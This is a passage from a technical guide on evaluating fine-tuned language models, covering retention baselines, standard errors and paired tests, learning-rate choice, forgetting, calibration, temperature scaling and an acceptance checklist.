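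The base model has to answer the same new questions as the fine-tuned model. Suppose the base model gets a group of facts right 90% of the time, regardless of how the questions are worded. If the developer builds a retention test from facts it answered correctly once, the base model will get about 10% of them wrong the second time. Without that baseline, the developer would blame fine-tuning for a 10-point loss. The same effect makes some conflicts seem to disappear, because the developer selected questions that the base model had answered incorrectly.

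A developer who checks a fine-tuned model only on MMLU could miss most of the damage to its general abilities. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, measured nine kinds of ability in Qwen2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning. Most of the losses were in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics, responses with a required format and refusals of harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, were fairly stable.

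Testing all nine abilities for every training run takes a lot of computation, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a smaller set. They found that a mathematics test, a test of harmful requests and MMLU led to the same choice of training settings as all nine when the new task was science questions. The same was true for two other tasks. The developer still needs a separate test of known facts.

### How large a difference has to be

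A model with accuracy $a$ on $n$ randomly chosen questions has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.4 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 1.9 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more in either direction about 30% of the time. Many of the gains described in earlier sections are about this size.

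A paired test is more sensitive. Both models answer the same questions, and the developer counts only those that exactly one model gets right. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the new model alone is right on 60 and the old model alone on 40. The gain is 2 percentage points and the standard error is $\sqrt{60+40}/1000$, or 1.0 point, so the gain is two standard errors from zero. If the counts were 160 and 140, the gain would be the same but the standard error would be 1.7 points.

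Five wordings of each of the 466 true corrections in the invented dataset make 2,330 prompts, but these prompts are not independent, because a model that has learned a fact will usually answer all five wordings correctly. The developer should average the results for each fact and calculate the standard error from the 466 averages.

A paired test compares two particular trained models. To compare two methods, the developer also has to train with each one several times, because the random order of the data affects the result. When Joshi and colleagues taught a model to use software tools, its gain had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across three runs. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods would then have a standard error of 2.1 points. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 14 runs per method. On science questions the standard deviation was 1.2 points, so three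 runs per method would be enough.

Choosing the best of many runs creates another error. If 21 training settings were equally good and their test errors were independent, the highest score on 1,000 questions would overstate the model's true accuracy by about 2.6 points on average. The developer should choose the settings on one set of questions and report accuracy on another.

### Controls

A claimed cure for knowledge conflicts has to beat more than an untuned run of ordinary SFT. Four comparisons cover most of the alternative explanations:

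- The base model without further training.
- Ordinary SFT, with its learning rate and batch size chosen by the same rule as the new method's and with as many attempts.
- The same treatment of randomly chosen examples. If dropping a random quarter of the data works as well as dropping the conflicts, finding the conflicts was unnecessary.
- For continued pretraining, an equal amount of general text followed by the same fine-tuning.

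Researchers increasingly tune ordinary SFT as carefully as the new method they are testing. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) compares a new training method for mathematics with ordinary SFT and DFT at five learning rates, and the new method outperforms both at all five.

### The learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and lowering it is the easiest way to reduce forgetting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained models to do medical calculations from patient notes and to judge how well products match a search query. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the models usually learned the new task about as well as at higher rates and kept much more of their ability to do mathematics, write code and follow instructions. Many studies that reported severe forgetting had used rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

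Lin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the general loss. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, the general loss is at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the step size and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so even very small steps don't guarantee that nothing is lost. In another result, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of improbable tokens per example. An example with four times as many improbable tokens therefore needs steps half as large. This fits their finding that models trained on short labels tolerated higher rates than models trained on written-out reasoning.

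Joshi and colleagues confirmed the main finding in November 2026. In their tool-use experiment, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of general ability. A developer who chose settings only by the new-task score would have picked the run that did more damage to general ability. They suggest choosing the settings with the highest sum of new-task gain and change in general ability. On science questions, choosing settings without considering general ability gained another 2.2 points on the task but lost another 7.1 elsewhere.

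Even with a tuned learning rate, ordinary SFT did worse than a form of self-distillation in which the model trains on its own answers with guidance from a copy that has seen the correct one. On US bar exam questions, the best ordinary SFT run by Joshi and colleagues' rule gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 in general ability, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When they allowed a general loss of at most 3 points, ordinary SFT gained only 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

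Their search procedure took four tuning runs per task instead of 21. It starts with the smallest batch size and a mid-range learning rate, then tries lower rates if general ability has fallen by more than 2 points and higher rates otherwise. It found the best settings for two of the three tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the third.

Reported losses of general ability after SFT can still be very large. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 points. In one test, SFT raised mathematics accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. Given Joshi and colleagues' results, such losses are hard to interpret without a comparison across learning rates.

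There is also a counterexample. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-14B-Base trained for one pass through the data at two different rates:

| Test | Before training | Rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Rate of $10^{-5}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 69.3% | 58.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 54.3% | 40.5% |
| TruthfulQA (helpfulness) | 94.4% | 79.3% | 61.6% |

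The lower learning rate did more harm on all three benchmarks. A second pass at that rate restored MMLU-Pro but barely changed the other two. Both rates are at least ten times as high as Lin and colleagues' $10^{-6}$, so the results don't directly contradict theirs. The lower rate may have left the model partway through learning a new style of answer. The developer has to test several rates rather than assume that the lower of two is safer.

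### TALR against its own control

Lin and colleagues proposed Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR) for the loss that remains at a low learning rate. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its weight for a label token with probability $p_t$ as

$$w_t = \max\big(p_t^{1/\tau},\, 0.01\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the median loss of the examples in the current batch. If $\tau$ is 1, TALR's weight is the same as DFT's but with a floor of 0.01. A label that starts at 1% probability gets this minimum weight whenever $\tau$ is 1 or less, so TALR slows belief correction much as DFT does.

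Lin and colleagues included the control that many papers leave out, ordinary SFT at the same low rate. These are the medical calculation results:

| Model | Ordinary SFT: task / general | TALR: task / general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% / 62.0% | 48.1% / 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% / 78.4% | 48.9% / 78.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% / 67.3% | 53.4% / 71.5% |
| Average | 53.4% / 69.2% | 50.1% / 71.7% |

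On average, TALR preserved 2.5 more points of general ability than ordinary SFT but scored 3.3 points lower on the task. Ordinary SFT has a slightly higher total under Joshi and colleagues' rule of adding the two scores. TALR is worthwhile only for a developer who values general ability more than the new task.

LoRA did badly in the same comparison, averaging 18.1% on the task and 49.0% in general ability. But LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the shared rate of $10^{-6}$ was probably far too low for it to learn the task. Each method needs its own learning-rate search.

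### Divergence from the base model

These searches would take less computation if a warning sign of forgetting could be measured without general tests. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, propose the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' predictions on the new task. They found that this divergence determines how much a model forgets. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, which they attribute to its smaller divergence.

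Their explanation is that reinforcement learning samples answers the model is already likely to give and shifts probability toward the rewarded ones, so it tends to find a solution close to the base model. SFT pulls the model toward outside answers, which may be much further from the base model. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with the mathematics dataset GSM8K lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

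Neither approach helps much with a confident mistake, because the model rarely produces the right answer. Correcting a belief also requires some divergence. Moving a model from 95% on the old answer and 5% on the label to the reverse produces a KL divergence of 2.65 nats. Filling a gap by raising the label from 5%, as one of twenty equally likely answers, to 95% produces the same divergence. Yet Clemente and colleagues found far more damage from contradictions than from new facts, so divergence alone does not determine forgetting. Divergence is therefore most useful for comparing runs that have learned the same labels.

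Joshi and colleagues dispute that training on the model's own answers is what prevents forgetting, since ordinary SFT with gentle settings retained general ability about as well in several of their experiments. Their results are still compatible with a link between forgetting and divergence from the base model, because gentle SFT may also stay close to that model. They tracked how far the weights moved and how the new task's loss changed, but neither measure distinguished the harmful runs from the safe ones. They did not track KL divergence, and until someone tests it across learning rates in this way, a developer can use it to stop suspicious runs early but not to replace the retention tests.

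### How fine-tuning changes confidence

Even if a model does well on the first two measurements, its confidence can still be misleading. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that training a model on facts it already knows makes it overconfident. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on a fixed number of science questions, varying the share it could already answer. As that share rose, the model's calibration got worse, both on similar questions and in other subjects.

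The loss function explains much of the overconfidence. When a model already gives the label a probability of 90%, training can still reduce the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 by raising that probability to 99%, although the answer doesn't change. With known questions, accuracy on the test set stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. Eventually the model's average confidence exceeded 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

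This is in tension with the earlier advice to mix corrections with many questions the model already answers correctly, because those questions protect its knowledge but inflate its confidence. Removing them does not reliably help, since dropping a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

Wang and colleagues' alternative, CogCalib, keeps all the examples but restrains confidence on the ones the model has mastered:

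$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\mathcal{L}_{CE} \le t]\;\mathcal{L}_{cal}$$

The second term applies only if the loss on the example is at or below a threshold $t$, which the method updates during training. The method tests the current model on a separate set of questions and sets $t$ to the loss that best separates right from wrong answers. One choice for $\mathcal{L}_{cal}$ is label smoothing, which lowers the label's target probability below 100%. With a smoothing of 0.1 and four options, the target is 92.5% for the label and 2.5% for each of the others.

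These are the calibration errors for Llama3-8B, in points:

| Dataset | Ordinary SFT | Temperature scaling | CogCalib with label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 11.2 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| WinoGrande, small | 20.5 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 14.8 | 11.5 | 4.1 |
| BoolQ | 9.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.1 points. Applying the extra term to all examples, or to a random selection of them, reduced accuracy, so distinguishing mastered from unmastered examples seems to matter. The benefit was smaller in unfamiliar subjects. After training on OpenBookQA, the model's calibration error on psychology questions was 23.4 points with ordinary SFT and still 14.8 with CogCalib.

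CogCalib should allow fine-tuning to correct a model's beliefs. A label that contradicts the model starts with a high loss, so CogCalib trains on it normally and restrains confidence only after the model has learned it. It treats a false label the same way. Wang and colleagues defined unknown facts using SLiCK, which doesn't distinguish labels that contradict the model's beliefs from labels that fill gaps in its knowledge, so it is unclear whether corrected beliefs end up well calibrated.

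SFT doesn't always worsen calibration. Xie and colleagues reduced Qwen3-4B's average calibration error from 16.3 points to 3.4 by fine-tuning it on seven tasks. The model started out overconfident after reinforcement learning, and the training data included questions asking whether its own answers were correct. This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' because they compared different training sets, while Xie and colleagues compared a model before and after training.

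### Do confidence scores still rank answers correctly?

For longer answers, developers can choose among many confidence scores, such as the average probability of the tokens or the agreement between several samples. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests how fine-tuning affects 12 of these scores across six models and three tasks (translation, answering questions about a text, and mathematics), for a total of 216 combinations.

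The study uses the prediction-rejection ratio. A system rejects its answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and records the average quality of those that remain. The ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random rejection and for an ideal order that rejects the worst answers first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

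Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers. The ideal order rejects both wrong answers first, so the share of right answers among those remaining goes from 50% to 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 79%. Random rejection averages 50%. If rejecting answers by score removes a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, the shares are 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 67%. The ratio is (67 − 50)/(79 − 50), or about 0.57. A ratio of 1 means the ranking is perfect, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse than chance.

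The ratio depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, so it can't detect uniform overconfidence. The paper calls this ranking "calibration", but expected calibration error measures a different property.

After fine-tuning, the ratio was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant). The split is this even partly because some of the scores, such as entropy, are higher when the model is less confident, and the researchers didn't reverse their sign. When entropy becomes a better guide to errors, its ratio becomes more negative and counts as worse. For BART, a small older model, the ratio on questions about a text rose by 0.63 for token probability and fell by 0.64 for token entropy, although both changes are improvements.

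Average token probability alone avoids this problem. It became a better guide in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five declines were in mathematics, where the smallest models probably solved so few problems that the ranking meant little. This is more encouraging than the main result, but a developer can't assume a score will keep working, because the ratio sometimes fell by as much as 0.29 between one training epoch and the next.

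The paper also shows that confidence can rise without any improvement in quality. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about a text, further training made 51% of its answers more confident and worse, and only 12% less confident and better. Confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data. A developer should therefore test the confidence score on questions unlike the training examples, where misplaced confidence may be hardest to notice.

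### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct overconfidence after training is temperature scaling, which applies one temperature $\tau$ to all the model's predictions:

$$P_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The developer chooses the $\tau$ that minimizes the loss on held-out questions with correct labels. Values above 1 lower the model's confidence. The president example shows what changes and what doesn't:

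| Answer | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ | $\tau = 5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donald Trump | 94.7% | 76.6% | 52.2% |
| Joe Biden | 4.7% | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| Barack Obama | 0.6% | 6.3% | 19.2% |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so "Donald Trump" remains the top answer at every temperature. If the correct answer is "Joe Biden", a temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence in the wrong answer but doesn't correct it.

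Lower confidence can still be useful, for example when a system answers only if its confidence is at least 80% and otherwise refers the question to a person. Such a system would name the wrong president without scaling, but would abstain with $\tau = 2$. It would also abstain on every other question with the same logits. If the top answer is correct for 77 of 100 such questions, the scaled confidence of 76.6% is almost perfectly calibrated, but the system withholds 77 correct answers to avoid 23 errors.

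On questions with two options, scaling doesn't change which answers the model is most confident in. Requiring 80% confidence after scaling with $\tau = 2$ selects the same answers as requiring 94% before it. The benefit is that answers given 80% confidence are now right about 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues found that scaled models were more accurate on the answers above any given threshold, but part of that gain comes from answering fewer questions.

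A temperature that suits one kind of question can also be badly wrong for another. When Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature to a model's free-text answers and applied it to multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, the calibration error rose from 12.7 to 40.7 points. In another case, it rose from 8.0 to 54.8 points on questions that the model answered with 65.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 34.8 points of error, so scaling must have made the model severely underconfident.

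### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Temperature scaling needs labelled questions, which may be scarce in a specialist field. Luo and colleagues instead use the pretrained model as a reference, since it is usually better calibrated than the tuned one. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), gives both models the same unlabelled questions and keeps only those on which their top answers match. It then chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities on these questions closest to the pretrained model's.

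Disagreements between the pretrained and tuned models would distort the fitted temperature. Suppose fine-tuning has corrected a belief, so that the pretrained model gives "Donald Trump" 90% and "Joe Biden" 10%, while the tuned model gives "Joe Biden" 95%. Matching the pretrained model would mean lowering "Joe Biden" to 10%. But with only two options, temperature scaling can't lower the top answer below 50%, so the best fit for this question is an infinite temperature. With more options, the best temperature can be finite, but disagreements still tend to raise it.

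Even a few questions on which the models disagree can distort the tuned model's confidence on every question. Suppose the tuned model assigns 95% probability to its top answer on each of a set of two-option questions. The pretrained model has the same top answer on 80% of the questions and assigns it 80% probability. Fitting the temperature to the pretrained model's probabilities on these questions alone gives a value of about 2.1, which lowers the tuned model's confidence to 80%. On the other 20% of questions, the pretrained model assigns the tuned model's answer a probability of only 20%. Including them raises the temperature to about 3.9 and lowers the confidence to 68%. If the tuned model is right 80% of the time on both groups, it is now underconfident by 12 points.

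DACA reduced the average calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.7 points to 8.6. Ordinary temperature scaling, using a small set of labelled questions in each subject, reduced it to 9.7. The pretrained model that guides DACA doesn't have to be related to the model being recalibrated. With the pretrained Gemma-3-12B as a guide, DACA reduced GPT-4o's error on medical questions from 21.2 points to 7.0.

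DACA can't detect overconfidence about facts that fine-tuning has corrected. A successful correction makes the fine-tuned model disagree with the pretrained one, so DACA excludes the corrected facts from the fit, then applies to them a temperature chosen on other questions. Where fine-tuning failed and both models give the same wrong answer, DACA keeps whatever confidence the pretrained model has in that answer. A developer who has verified labels for the conflicting facts should use some of them to check the recalibrated confidence.

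### Accepting or rejecting the model

The order of these checks puts the most decisive ones first:

1. Before training, set a minimum share of conflicts to correct and a maximum acceptable loss of known facts and general ability. Put aside separate questions for choosing settings and for the final test.
2. Train ordinary SFT at several learning rates and choose the best run by task gain and retention together. This is the model to beat.
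3. Ask the base model, the best SFT run and the treated model about the verified conflicts in new wordings. Reject the treatment if it corrects too few, or if it neither corrects more than the best SFT run in a paired test nor preserves more knowledge.
4. Check the corrected facts in multiple-choice form, in tasks that depend on them and under challenge. If the old answer returns, the correction is incomplete.
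5. Test known facts and general ability, including tasks with written answers. Require the whole confidence interval to fall within the acceptable loss. With a limit of 2 points, a measured loss of 1 point with a standard error of 1 point is inconclusive, so the developer needs more questions.
6. Ask open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and look for harmful or deceptive answers. Reject the model if they have become more common.
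7. Fit a temperature on one set of held-out questions and measure calibration on another, with the conflicting facts reported separately. If only this check fails, keep the model but don't let the system rely on its confidence.
8. Repeat the training with at least two new random seeds, and more if the results vary widely. Accept the treatment only if the gains and the limits on losses hold across the runs.
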